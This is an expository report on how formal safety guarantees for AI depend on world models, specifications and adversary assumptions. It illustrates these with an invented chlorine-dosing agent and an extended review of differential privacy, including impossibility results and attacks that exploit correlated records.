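# What Formal Safety Guarantees for AI Can Promise When They Depend on World Models

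## What a formal safety guarantee says and what it assumes

A formal safety guarantee for an AI system is a mathematical proof that the system's behaviour has a stated safety property. Engineers have long written such proofs for aircraft controllers, medical devices and parts of operating systems, a practice called formal verification. Unlike a test, which examines a single case, a proof can cover every case that the mathematics describes. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) states that verification gives certainty "for all possible cases within a given model", so the guarantee is only as reliable as the model.

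Every such proof therefore shows only that the property holds if the environment behaves as described and attackers can do only the things listed. It does not show that these conditions are met, so a system with a valid guarantee can still be dangerous if the conditions never held or no longer hold.

### The parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes equipping AI systems with quantitative guarantees that rely on three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions. The *safety specification* is a formal statement, in the terms of the world model, of which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* is the procedure that proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification within the world model.

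The rest of this report uses an invented example, the *dosing agent*, an AI system that sets the daily chlorine dose at a waterworks. Too little chlorine lets microbes survive, and too much is itself hazardous. Under the US federal regulation in the eCFR, chlorine in water entering the pipes may not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours, and the Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Maximum Residual Disinfectant Levels (MRDLs)* sets a ceiling of 4.0. Suppose the specification counts a dose as unsafe if it takes the chlorine level in water leaving the works outside the range from 0.2 to 4.0 at any moment of the day. The world model describes how temperature, flow and organic matter in the river use up chlorine. The verifier then produces a theorem that, within the world model, the chance of an unsafe dose on a given day is at most $10^{-6}$, or one in a million.

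Chlorine controllers of roughly this kind exist in simulation. In *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026) evolved neural networks that control chlorine injection at five points in a pipe network. Nobody can run such experiments on a live water supply, so they used EPANET, a standard hydraulic simulator. Because EPANET was too slow for training, they trained another neural network to imitate it and evolved the controllers against the imitation. The controllers have no formal guarantee, but if someone proved one safe against the imitation network, the theorem would be about a model of EPANET, which is itself a model of the pipes.

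A finite proof can cover an unlimited number of situations. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes the usual method for proving that a program never does a certain bad thing. The prover looks for an *invariant*, a property that is true in every starting state, stays true after each step of the program, and rules out the bad thing. Each of these conditions concerns a single state or step, so the prover can establish it from the program's code. Induction on the number of steps then extends the result to every run.

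Kang and Kim also list what an accepted proof depends on but does not establish. The verifier must accept only genuine proofs, the axioms must be consistent, the definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the deployed system must not be able to do anything that its model cannot. These assumptions are part of the *trusted base*, which is everything a proof relies on without proving it, including hardware models and translation tools. Faults do occur in the trusted base. For example, the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed one soundness bug in version 4.32.1 and three more in version 4.34.0. But the same checker and axioms serve many proofs, whereas engineers have to judge the match between model and deployed system again for each deployment.

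Good design can shrink the trusted base but not eliminate it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a scheme in which an AI agent must attach a proof to every payment or message it wants to send, and a small program checks the proof before anything happens. The parties don't need to trust the agent, but they still need to trust the proof checker, the software around it and the descriptions of what the agent's tools do in the world.

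### Wrong model, wrong specification, wrong adversary

*Misspecification* means that the real world does not match the assumed model, or any model in the assumed set. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with a case from October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles. The radar had picked up the rising moon. Smith argued that a proof of correctness would probably not have exposed the problem, because the designers had based both the program and the specification on a model that left out the moon. Since a proof compares the program with the specification, and neither with the world, he wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". Dalrymple and colleagues draw a milder conclusion from much the same premise. They argue that any strategy for making AI safe rests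 on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that using a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

The dosing agent's model might similarly leave out an algal bloom upstream that consumes chlorine faster than anything the model includes. Good predictions on ordinary days offer little protection against this. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that learned world models usually leave their operating assumptions and limits outside the model, so engineers need another way to notice when those assumptions no longer hold.

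A specification can be wrong even when the model is right. Smith gives the example of a program that must factor a number C, where the specification requires only that A × B = C. Given 14, the program can meet it by returning 1 and 14. If the author then forbids 1, −1 and −14 still pass. Proof checkers don't catch this kind of mistake. Lean checks a proof against the problem statement, as *AutoAssumption* (2026) notes, and a person has to check the statement against the field it describes. The dosing agent's specification covers only water leaving the works, so it permits water whose chlorine decays completely before it reaches a distant tap. It also permits high levels of the by-products that chlorine forms in the pipes, which Monsia and colleagues link to several cancers.

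Smith thought that systems most often fail because of their models. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, traces "virtually all accidents involving software" to unsafe requirements. These views are related, because an engineer who leaves something out of the model, such as the moon, is unlikely to write a requirement about it.

The remaining assumption concerns the *adversary*, the attacker against whom the proof is supposed to hold. It covers both what the attacker can do and what the attacker knows. For example, a proof that allows for an attacker who can falsify one of the waterworks' three sensors does not cover an attacker who can falsify two. An adversary's *prior* is the probability distribution that describes what the attacker believes before seeing the system's output, and the *posterior* is the prior updated on that output by Bayes' rule.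 *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) models outside knowledge in this way and measures what an adversary has learned by the distance between posteriors.

Suppose the waterworks publishes its daily dose, and a competitor wants to know whether a local brewery has shut down. A low dose is three times as likely if the brewery has shut down as if it hasn't. A competitor who initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a shutdown will, after seeing a low dose, raise that to 0.1 × 3 / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1), or 25 percent. One who initially thinks the chance is 50 percent will raise it to 75 percent. A promise that nobody will become more than 30 percent sure that the brewery has shut down therefore holds for the first competitor but fails for the second.

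### What an inaccurate model costs

For errors in the world model there is a standard measure. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. In the form that *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) uses for learned models, with A ranging over all events, it is

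$$d = \sup_A \, |P_{\text{world}}(A) - P_{\text{model}}(A)|.$$

The distance is 0 when every event has the same probability under the model and the world, and 1 when some event is certain under one and has no chance under the other.

The inequality that matters for safety follows in one step. Harm is an event like any other, so the gap between its two probabilities cannot exceed the largest gap:

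$$P_{\text{world}}(\text{harm}) \le P_{\text{model}}(\text{harm}) + d.$$

The dosing agent's proved figure is 0.000001. If the model is at distance 0.01 from the real river, which would be a very good model, the bound is 0.010001. The guarantee weakens from one unsafe day in 2,700 years to about one in a hundred days. More work on the proof hardly helps, because even if the verifier brought its figure down to one in a billion, the bound would still be 0.010000001.

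This is an upper bound, and the true risk may be far lower, since a model can be wrong about things that don't affect chlorine. But the true risk can also come close to the bound. If the model is exact on 99 days in 100, and on the other day an algal bloom makes the dose unsafe, the true risk is 0.01000099, which is almost equal to the bound.

Model error weakens the guarantee more over longer periods. If the daily bound holds whatever happened on earlier days, the proved figure caps the chance of at least one unsafe dose in a year at about 0.04 percent. With the model error included, the cap is about 97 percent. That is close to *vacuous*, the term for a bound too weak to exclude anything (or for a theorem whose hypotheses can never all hold). *RECREG* (2026), a method for checking a learning system's actions before it takes them, limits the accumulated error by dividing a fixed error budget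 by the number of steps it looks ahead and requiring the learned model's error at each step to stay within that share.

All this assumes that someone knows d, and small distances are very hard to establish from data. Over n independent days, the distance between the model's records and the world's is at most n × d. If d is $10^{-6}$, enough to double the dosing agent's proved risk, the distance over ten years of daily records is at most 0.00365, so no statistical test on those records could tell the faulty model from a perfect one much better than chance. Evidence that a model is this accurate would have to come from chemistry and engineering.

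Where nobody can put a number on the distance, there is a cruder way to reckon. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, treat the soundness of a safety argument as itself uncertain. Let q be the chance that the argument has a flaw, and let $r_{\text{sound}}$ and $r_{\text{flawed}}$ be the risk of catastrophe without and with one. The overall risk is then

$$(1 - q)\, r_{\text{sound}} + q\, r_{\text{flawed}}.$$

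A risk report supplies only $r_{\text{sound}}$, the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. In an example from Ord and colleagues, that figure is one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. Ord and colleagues argue that an unknown flaw is more likely to mean the true risk is higher than stated than lower, because practically every other possible value is above a figure this close to zero.

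Ord and colleagues take their flaw rate partly from an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. That estimate is a poor guide to machine-checked proofs, because the checking removes most calculation errors. But Ord and colleagues also count inadequate theories and inadequate models as flaws, and proof checking does little about either. Their example of a model failure is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954 that yielded 15 megatons. The designers had predicted 4 to 8 because their model of the reactions left out the contribution of lithium-7.

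### Kinds of promise and what becomes of them

The dosing agent's theorem is an *absolute promise*, a claim that a bad outcome will not happen or has at most a given probability. A *comparative promise* claims that a bad outcome is at most a stated number of times as likely as under a named alternative. For example, the waterworks might promise that an unsafe dose is at most twice as likely with the agent as with the human operators' present schedule. A comparative promise can be much easier to defend, because if the agent never chooses any dose more than twice as often as the operators would under the same conditions, the factor of two holds for that day regardless of the river's condition. But it can also be much weaker. If the river becomes so dirty that the operators fail one day in ten, the agent may fail one day in five without breaking the promise.

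A false assumption can affect a guarantee in three ways. It can void the guarantee. If the proof assumed that the river's demand for chlorine never exceeds some level and a bloom exceeds it, the theorem gives no information about that day, and the risk could be anything from zero to one. It can weaken the guarantee by a known amount, as when someone has measured or argued for a distance d and adds it to the proved figure. Or it can leave the guarantee standing, because the guarantee is weaker and never used that assumption. The outcome also depends on which assumption is false. The factor of two still holds during a bloom, but it is void if the operators don't follow the schedule in the files.

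Privacy theory is a useful precedent because its researchers have argued for two decades over what a proof is worth when an adversary knows more than expected or when people's records depend on one another. The debate is about differential privacy. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) replaced an absolute promise that cannot be achieved with a comparative one, and critics and defenders have worked out in detail which promises still hold when an assumption is false.

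## Differential privacy and the move from absolute to comparative promises

### Dalenius's definition of disclosure

Statistical agencies collect confidential answers from people and publish tables computed from them. In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a disclosure occurs if the published statistics let someone determine a fact about a person more accurately than they could without them. This definition covers everyone in the population, including people who never took part in the survey, and facts the survey never asked about.

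The US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) reprinted Dalenius's definition of disclosure nearly word for word. One of its sample tables shows that even an average can disclose individual benefits. The table gives the average monthly benefit of 36 recipients in one state as $190. A reader who also knows that the programme pays nobody more than $190 can work out that all 36 receive exactly that amount. The committee advised agencies not to aim for zero disclosure in this sense, because that would end a large proportion of the releases they were then making.

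Computer scientists later treated the absence of disclosure as a goal. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) writes it as

$$\Pr[P(i) \mid M(D)] \approx \Pr[P(i)],$$

where P(i) is any property of person i and M(D) is what the agency publishes from the data D. The left side is an adversary's posterior and the right side is the prior, so the goal is that nobody changes their mind about anyone. This is an absolute promise, and for any useful release it is impossible to keep.

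### Why outside knowledge defeats the absolute promise

*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) gives an example about the radio host Terry Gross. Suppose her exact height is sensitive, and a database reveals the average heights of women of different nationalities. An adversary knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact alone reveals little about her height, but the adversary can use it with the published average to calculate her exact height, even if she isn't in the database.

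Their proof extends this example to any useful release. A release is useful only if its readers learn answers they could not have guessed. Dwork and Naor write those answers as a string of bits, w, and suppose that the data also contain an ℓ-bit secret, y, whose discovery would count as a breach of privacy. They then imagine an informant who has seen the data and sends the adversary a single message.

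1. The informant computes w from the data and distils from it a shorter string r, which has ℓ bits and is almost perfectly random. The tool for this is a *randomness extractor*, a function that takes w and a random seed s.
2. The informant combines y with r bit by bit, writing 0 where the two bits agree and 1 where they differ. If y is 1011 and r is 0110, the result is 1101.
3. The informant sends the seed s and the combined string 1101. Someone who hasn't read the release can't tell what r is, so to them 1101 could stand for any secret. Cryptographers call this a one-time pad.
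4. The adversary reads the release, learns w, uses s to compute r, and combines 0110 with 1101 to get back 1011.

In the height example, the two-inch difference is the coded message and the Lithuanian average is the key.

The theorem compares an adversary who has both the message and the release with someone who has only the message. Let γ be the chance that the data contain no secret of the right length, μ the greatest chance of finding a secret from the release without the message, and η the extractor's error. The adversary succeeds with probability at least 1 − γ, and the person with only the message succeeds with probability at most μ + η + 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. If γ, μ and η are each 1 percent and the secret has 20 bits, reading the release raises the chance of a breach by at least about 97 percentage points. The smaller μ is, the better the release protects secrets against people with no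 outside knowledge, and the larger this minimum increase becomes.

The argument requires w to be hard to guess. No value of w can have a probability above about 2<sup>−3ℓ</sup>, which for a 20-bit secret means about 60 bits of unpredictability. Adding noise to the release doesn't block the attack, because Dwork and Naor replace the extractor with a *fuzzy extractor*, which produces the same r from any string close enough to w. A release accurate enough to be useful is therefore also accurate enough to serve as the key.

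One counterexample is enough to defeat a promise about every adversary, even if no such informant exists and Dwork and Naor themselves call their adversary "arguably contrived". To rescue the promise, an agency would have to say which facts adversaries do not know. Ordinary knowledge can also defeat the promise. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* gives the example of a health insurer that knows nothing of the link between smoking and lung disease, reads a clinical study, and raises its premiums for smokers. Alice was never in the study, but she pays more because she smokes, which is the only outside fact the insurer needs. No technique could have spared her without also suppressing the finding.

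Dwork and Naor point out that encryption does meet a standard much like Dalenius's, because the intended recipient has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. When statistics are published, the adversary is one of the readers and can use anything learned from the release as a key.

### The definition of differential privacy

Dwork and her colleague Frank McSherry responded by changing the comparison. Instead of comparing the world with and without the release, they compared a release that uses a person's record with one that doesn't. A randomised algorithm K gives *ε-differential privacy* if, for all data sets D₁ and D₂ that differ by the presence of at most one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

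$$\Pr[K(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[K(D_2) \in S].$$

Adding or removing one person's record can raise or lower the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>. The limit applies in both directions because D₁ and D₂ are interchangeable. The set S could contain, for example, every output that would lead an insurer to refuse Alice cover. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, and at ε = 1 it is about 2.72. At ε = 0 privacy is perfect, but the output is useless because it cannot depend on the data at all.

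Every probability in this inequality comes from the algorithm's own random choices, and none describes the population or the adversary. We can therefore prove the inequality from the algorithm alone, and a mistaken belief about the people in the data can't make it false. The guarantee still depends on a trusted base: the software must match the algorithm on paper, its random numbers must be random, and the *curator*, the party that holds the raw data, must not leak the data some other way.

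The definition needs a ratio because a limit on total variation distance, the measure that the previous section applied to model error, would allow algorithms that expose someone every time they run. For example, an algorithm could pick one of a million people at random and publish that person's full record. Changing one record moves the probability of any output by at most one in a million, so the algorithm would meet even a strict limit on total variation distance. It fails the ratio test for every ε, because the output "Alice, positive" has a probability of one in a million if her record is positive and zero if it is negative.

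In *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics*, Bailie, Gong and Meng (2026) count more than 200 formulations of differential privacy. One common variant compares data sets that differ in the value of one person's record, rather than in whether that record is present. Changing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so an algorithm that satisfies the presence-or-absence definition with ε satisfies this variant with at most 2ε.

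### Randomised response

The simplest algorithm of this kind, *randomised response*, is older than the definition. The statistician Stanley Warner published it in 1965 as a survey technique for questions that people prefer not to answer honestly. *Differential Privacy Fundamentals* (2021) analyses a version in which each person's published answer to a yes-or-no question is true with probability 3/4 and false otherwise.

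The published answer is yes with probability 3/4 if a person's true answer is yes, and 1/4 if it is no. The ratio between these probabilities is 3, as it is for a published no. So e<sup>ε</sup> = 3, and ε = ln 3, or about 1.10, in the variant of differential privacy where one record changes value.

Suppose an adversary thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain respondent's true answer is yes, and then sees a published yes. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is

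$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.75}{0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9 \times 0.25} = 0.25.$$

A published no would lower it to about 3.6 percent. The respondent's own answer cannot move this adversary's estimate beyond these two figures, though other people's answers can if they are correlated with hers, as the next section discusses. The competitor watching for a brewery shutdown made the same jump, but somebody had to estimate that ratio of 3 because it was a fact about the brewery and the river, whereas the survey's designer sets the ratio here.

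The limit applies to the change in the odds, so the posterior has no fixed ceiling. For example, an adversary who starts at 90 percent confidence can reach 96 percent.

The survey can still estimate how many people have a true answer of yes. If 1,000 out of 10,000 do, the expected number of published yeses is 750 from them and 2,250 from everyone else, or 3,000 in total. An analyst who knows the probabilities can reverse this calculation to estimate the true count, with a typical error of about 87 people. Stronger privacy makes the estimate less accurate. For ε = 0.1, people could answer truthfully only 52.5 percent of the time, and the typical error would rise to about 1,000 people, as large as the true count.

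### Comparing two posteriors

The definition constrains the probabilities of outputs, but people usually worry about what others will conclude about them. Shiva Kasiviswanathan and Adam Smith connected the two in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*. They consider an adversary with any prior over the whole data set and compare its posterior after the actual release with its posterior after a hypothetical release, where the algorithm runs on the same data but with a fixed default value in place of Alice's record. On their account, privacy fails if the two posteriors are far apart.

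Differential privacy keeps the two posteriors close, as Bayes' rule shows. The posterior probability of a data set is its prior times the probability of the observed output given that data set, divided by the sum of such products over all possible data sets. In the variant of differential privacy where records change value, replacing Alice's record with a default value changes each output probability by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>. The numerator and denominator therefore each change by at most that factor, so the two posteriors can differ by a factor of at most e<sup>2ε</sup>. Both calculations use the same prior, so the bound holds for any prior, including one in which people's records depend on each other.

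The table shows how this differs from Dalenius's comparison. In the first row, Alice does take part in the smoking study, its results come from an algorithm with ε = 0.1, and without her record the insurer's estimate would rise from 5 to 15 percent. The second row shows the respondent from the previous example after a published yes.

| What the adversary believes | Before the release | After a release without her record | After a release with her record |
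|---|---|---|---|
| Alice has lung disease | 5% | 15% | 12.3% to 18.3% |
| The respondent's true answer is yes | 10% | 10% | 25% |

Dalenius's goal compares the first column of figures with the last. Alice's case violates that goal badly, since the insurer's estimate more than doubles. Differential privacy compares the last two columns. By that measure the study hardly affected Alice, because most of the change comes from a fact about smokers that the insurer would have learned without her. In the respondent's case, the whole change comes from her own record, but its factor of 2.5 is well within the permitted e<sup>2 ln 3</sup>, or 9.

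The two comparisons coincide for an adversary who already knows every record except one. Kasiviswanathan and Smith recount that the original work on differential privacy compared posterior with prior, but only for adversaries of this kind. Such an adversary learns nothing from a release that leaves out the remaining record, so the first two columns are equal. Dalenius's comparison therefore causes trouble with adversaries who, like the insurer, still have a lot to learn about people in general.

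Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, also interpret ε without an adversary, as a limit on an effect size: how much changing one data point changes the probability of each output. They measure this effect as a ratio of probabilities, as medical researchers do when they use relative risk to measure the effect of a treatment.

### Repeated releases

People's records appear in many databases, and combining releases that are each harmless can reveal private information. *Differential Privacy Fundamentals* gives an example that uses *k-anonymity*, a rule that every record in a published table must match at least k − 1 others in every column except the sensitive one. Two hospitals publish tables that obey the rule. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, where she lives, and that she visited both hospitals. In the first table she could be any of four patients,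 who have AIDS, heart disease or viral infections. In the second she could be any of six, who have AIDS, tuberculosis, flu or cancer. Only AIDS appears in both groups, so the employer learns that Alice has AIDS.

Differential privacy limits the combined loss. If two algorithms make their random choices independently, the probability of a pair of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities. One person's record can change the first probability by a factor of at most e<sup>ε₁</sup> and the second by at most e<sup>ε₂</sup>, so it can change the product by at most e<sup>ε₁+ε₂</sup>. This adding of privacy losses is called *composition*, and it holds even if neither organisation knows about the other.

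The sum can grow quickly. Suppose the survey asks the same respondent the same question five times, with fresh randomness each time, and every published answer is yes. The adversary's belief rises from 10 percent to 25, then 50, then 75, and is above 96 percent after the fifth round. By then the total ε is about 5.5, which allows the adversary's odds to change by a factor of up to 243, so the guarantee still holds but is very weak. Curators therefore treat ε as a budget, fixing the total in advance and dividing it among their releases.

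*21st Century Statistical Disclosure Limitation* (2023) describes how agencies used to assess each data product separately, on a "release and forget" model, and credits differential privacy as the first formal framework to control the cumulative risk. It controls the risk only from releases that have a finite ε, so if one of the hospitals publishes a k-anonymous table, that table has no ε to add to the sum. Although the losses add across organisations, nobody is in charge of the total.

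The error in a world model also adds up, as the dosing agent's daily bound did over a year. But a curator chooses ε and can stop when the privacy budget runs out, whereas the waterworks has to find out how wrong its model is.

### What was gained and what was given up

The main gain is that the differentially private promise holds whatever adversaries know, so the curator no longer needs a model of their knowledge. Dalenius's promise fails as soon as one reader has the right outside fact, and no agency can foresee which facts will be available in twenty years.

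The guarantee does not depend on keeping the method secret. According to *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023), the US Census Bureau protected its 2010 census by swapping data between records, and kept the algorithm confidential because it feared the details would help people undo the protection. For the 2020 census it used differential privacy and published the source code. The guarantee also gives people a reason to take part. Dwork and Naor note that a person gains very little by withholding or falsifying her data, since any harm that follows would have been almost as likely anyway.

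The definition gave up any limit on how much people learn in total, so Alice's premium will still go up. If the database is large, a differentially private algorithm can publish a very accurate average height for Lithuanian women, and the adversary will then know Terry Gross's height to within a fraction of an inch.

Some statisticians think this is no loss. *Toward a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* (2025) argues that an inference about someone should count as a disclosure risk only if it draws on that person's own record. In it, Jarmin and colleagues, most of whom work at the Census Bureau, score three measures of disclosure risk against a list of requirements. The measures are the adversary's final level of certainty, the change from prior to posterior, and the comparison behind differential privacy. None meets every requirement, but the differential privacy comparison meets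 the most and the adversary's final certainty meets the fewest. This result depends partly on the list, which requires that general statistical inferences not count as violations of confidentiality and so rules out Dalenius's standard from the start. Dwork and Naor's theorem is a better reason to give up that standard, because it doesn't rely on anyone's view of what should count as a violation.

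How certain an adversary ends up still matters to the people who decide what to publish. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) points out that a large relative increase in risk may not be concerning if the absolute risk starts very low. With ε = ln 3, randomised response can raise an adversary's belief from one in a million to about three in a million, or from 50 percent to 75 percent. The paper therefore advises policymakers to estimate what an adversary believes before the release. That estimate is a model of the adversary. If it is wrong, the absolute risk calculated from it is wrong too, but the bound on the ratio still holds.

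## Correlated records and what differential privacy does not promise

In 2011 the computer scientists Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala attacked a popular claim about differential privacy, that it "makes no assumptions about how data are generated". The definition contains no such assumption, but they were disputing what people take it to promise. As Tschantz and colleagues recount, Kifer and Machanavajjhala wanted a privacy definition to hide all evidence that a person took part in generating the data. They argued that the person's own record contains all this evidence only if people's records are *independent*, that is, if one record gives no information about another. The records of relatives, friends and colleagues are rarely independent.

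### The no-free-lunch theorem

Their main result concerns any algorithm that publishes something useful, such as a noisy count. A hospital can add *Laplace noise* to its count of cancer patients before publishing it. This noise is a random number whose probability density falls by a factor of e<sup>ε</sup> with each unit of distance from zero. One patient's data can change the true count by at most one, so it can change the probability of any published figure by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>. At ε = 0.1, the published count is typically off by about 14 patients.

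Kifer and Machanavajjhala measure usefulness by a very low standard, which they call the *discriminant*. An algorithm A has a discriminant ω(k, A) of at least c if there are k data sets D₁, …, D<sub>k</sub> and k non-overlapping sets of outputs S₁, …, S<sub>k</sub> such that, for every i,

$$\Pr[A(D_i) \in S_i] \ge c.$$

Someone who sees the output can then correctly identify which of the k data sets was used with probability at least c. The data sets can be as different as one likes. An algorithm is useless if it can't reliably distinguish even a hospital with no cancer patients from one full of them.

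Machanavajjhala's 2012 lecture *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, named after the 2011 paper, shows that the noisy count easily meets this standard. Suppose a hospital has 3,000 patients and there are ten possible data sets, with 300, 600, and so on up to 3,000 cancer patients. Each S<sub>i</sub> contains the figures within 100 of the true count for data set i. At ε = 0.1 the noise stays below 100 with probability 1 − e<sup>−10</sup>, so the discriminant for k = 10 is at least 0.9999.

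The no-free-lunch theorem applies to any sensitive question q with k possible answers and any algorithm A whose discriminant is above 1 − β. For any such q and A, there is a probability distribution over data sets under which all k answers are equally likely before an attacker sees A's output. An attacker who knows this distribution and sees the output can name the right answer with probability at least 1 − β.

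The proof takes k data sets that A can tell apart and that each give a different answer to q, and assumes that one of them is chosen at random. The output then reveals the data set, and therefore the answer. Such data sets are easy to find for a noisy count, because a single record hardly affects the count. Suppose the question is whether Bob has cancer, and the attacker knows that the hospital is equally likely to have 600 cancer patients, not including Bob, or 900, including him. If the published figure is 893, Bob almost certainly has cancer. An attacker who guesses "yes" when the figure is above 750 and "no" otherwise will be wrong about once in 6.5 million cases, even though the release satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.1.

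This proof, like Dwork and Naor's impossibility proof, needs only one bad case, so it holds even though nobody expects a hospital's total to depend on Bob in this way. In their proof an informant links the secret to the published total, whereas here the population does.

### The price of a promise without assumptions

According to the 2011 paper, a guarantee against every such distribution would require *free-lunch privacy*, which applies the factor e<sup>ε</sup> to every pair of data sets, not only to pairs that differ in one record. Machanavajjhala's lecture calls this assumptionless privacy.

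This requirement makes the discriminant tiny. Suppose A(D₁) lands in S₁ with probability at least c. Each of the other k − 1 data sets lands in its own set with probability at least c, so A(D₁) must land in each of those sets with probability at least e<sup>−ε</sup>c. The sets don't overlap, so these probabilities add up to at most 1, and therefore

$$c \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + k - 1}.$$

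With ε = 0.1 and k = 2, the limit is 52.5 percent. Someone using the release to guess whether none or all of the 3,000 patients have cancer would do barely better than a coin toss. Achieving this with Laplace noise would produce a typical error of about 42,000 patients.

A curator therefore has to give something up. Differential privacy keeps totals useful by limiting only the difference that one record makes. Kifer and Machanavajjhala would rather make assumptions about the data and keep a limit on what attackers learn. In a 2012 follow-up paper, they called privacy definitions without assumptions "a myth".

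### A family of ten

Their contagious disease example is much less contrived than a hospital's total that depends on Bob. Bob lives with nine relatives, and the disease infects either the whole household or nobody in it. A health agency publishes the number of cases at the household's address, with Laplace noise added at ε = 0.1. An attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Bob is infected.

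If Bob's illness affected only his own record, the odds could change by a factor of at most e<sup>0.1</sup>, or 1.105, and the attacker's belief could rise to 1.105 / 2.105, or 52.5 percent. But here ten records change together. To find the effect, line up eleven data sets, D₀ to D₁₀, with 0 to 10 infected members of the family. Each differs from the next in one record, so the definition applies at every step:

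$$\Pr[K(D_{10}) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[K(D_9) \in S] \le \dots \le e^{10\varepsilon} \Pr[K(D_0) \in S].$$

The effective privacy loss is 10 × 0.1 = 1.0. The odds can therefore change by a factor of e, or 2.72, and the attacker's belief can rise to 2.72 / 3.72, or 73 percent. The full increase occurs whenever the published figure is 10 or more, which happens half the time if the family is infected.

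*Group privacy* is the general rule that a group of k people has a privacy loss of at most kε. As Tschantz and colleagues note, it was already in Dwork's 2006 paper. The definition therefore limits how much a correlation can reveal, provided someone knows how many records are correlated. But the limit quickly becomes too weak to be useful as the group grows. For a boarding school of 100 pupils who are all infected or all healthy, it allows the attacker's belief to rise from 50 percent to 99.995 percent.

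A popular relaxation of differential privacy lets the inequality fail by a small probability δ, and this allowance grows even faster with group size. *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) gives the group's allowance as k · e<sup>kε</sup> · δ, which is about 27δ for Bob's family. The erratum corrects several arguments in Vadhan's survey that had dropped the factor k.

Correlations are often partial. *Dependence Makes You Vulnerable* (Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal, 2016) gives an example in which two people's records are numbers between 0 and 1, and the second is half the first plus an independent random part. If the first record changes from 0 to 1, the second rises by 0.5 on average, so their sum rises by 1.5. If the noise added to the sum limits the privacy loss for each record to ε, the loss for the first person's secret can be up to 1.5ε. The group privacy bound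 for two records is 2ε.

### Social networks and earlier releases

In a social network, one link can cause many others. Suppose Bob and Alice belong to different communities, and a researcher publishes a noisy count of the links between the communities. The noise can hide a single link. But if Bob and Alice's friendship brought their friends together, there may now be 300 more links between the communities than there would have been without it. At ε = 0.1, an attacker who can predict the totals with and without the friendship can almost always tell from the noisy count whether the friendship formed. Machanavajjhala points out in a lecture that under some models of how networks grow, the difference between the two totals grows at least linearly with the size of the network, so a fixed amount of noise can't hide it.

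Exact figures published earlier can also make records correlated. Machanavajjhala says such figures exist because the law requires them, citing a 2002 US Supreme Court case about the census, and because contracts entitle advertisers to exact totals. The blog post *Differential Privacy and Publicly Known Constraints* gives an example with salaries. Alice and nine colleagues are at the lowest of a company's salary levels. The company once revealed the exact differences in headcount between levels, for example that level 2 has ten more people than level 1. It now publishes the number of people at each level with Laplace noise added.

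Suppose there are 100 levels and ε = 1, so each count has a typical error of 1.4. Subtracting the known differences turns the 100 counts into 100 estimates of the number at level 1. Their average has a typical error of 0.14, so rounding it almost always gives the true number, 10. An attacker who knows that exactly nine people other than Alice are at level 1 can infer her salary.

The blog post then shows that the attack works just as well when the new release omits Alice's record. The other 99 counts are enough because the old figures link them all to level 1. An attacker who knows everyone else's salary doesn't need the new release, since the old differences alone reveal Alice's salary level. Researchers often call an attacker who knows all records but one a "strong adversary", but this attacker learns less from the new release than one who knows fewer records.

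### The Gowalla attack

Liu and colleagues tried to show that such correlations matter in real data. They used data from Gowalla, a social network whose members "checked in" at places they visited. From 196,591 users, they selected the 6,969 with at least ten check-ins around New York, San Francisco or Los Angeles. These users had made 98,802 check-ins and had 47,502 friendship links among them. The researchers summarised each user by the coordinates of the six places they visited most.

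In the scenario, a data holder sorts these location patterns into eight clusters, adds Laplace noise to each cluster's centre, and publishes the noisy centres. The attacker knows the other users' patterns and wants to find the target's. The attacker divides each city into a 20 × 20 grid and calculates where the cluster centres would be for every possible position of the target. The attacker then uses Bayes' rule to combine a prior with how well the calculated centres fit the published ones. One version of the attacker bases the prior on the number of other users in each grid cell. Another also gives more weight to cells near the target's friends.

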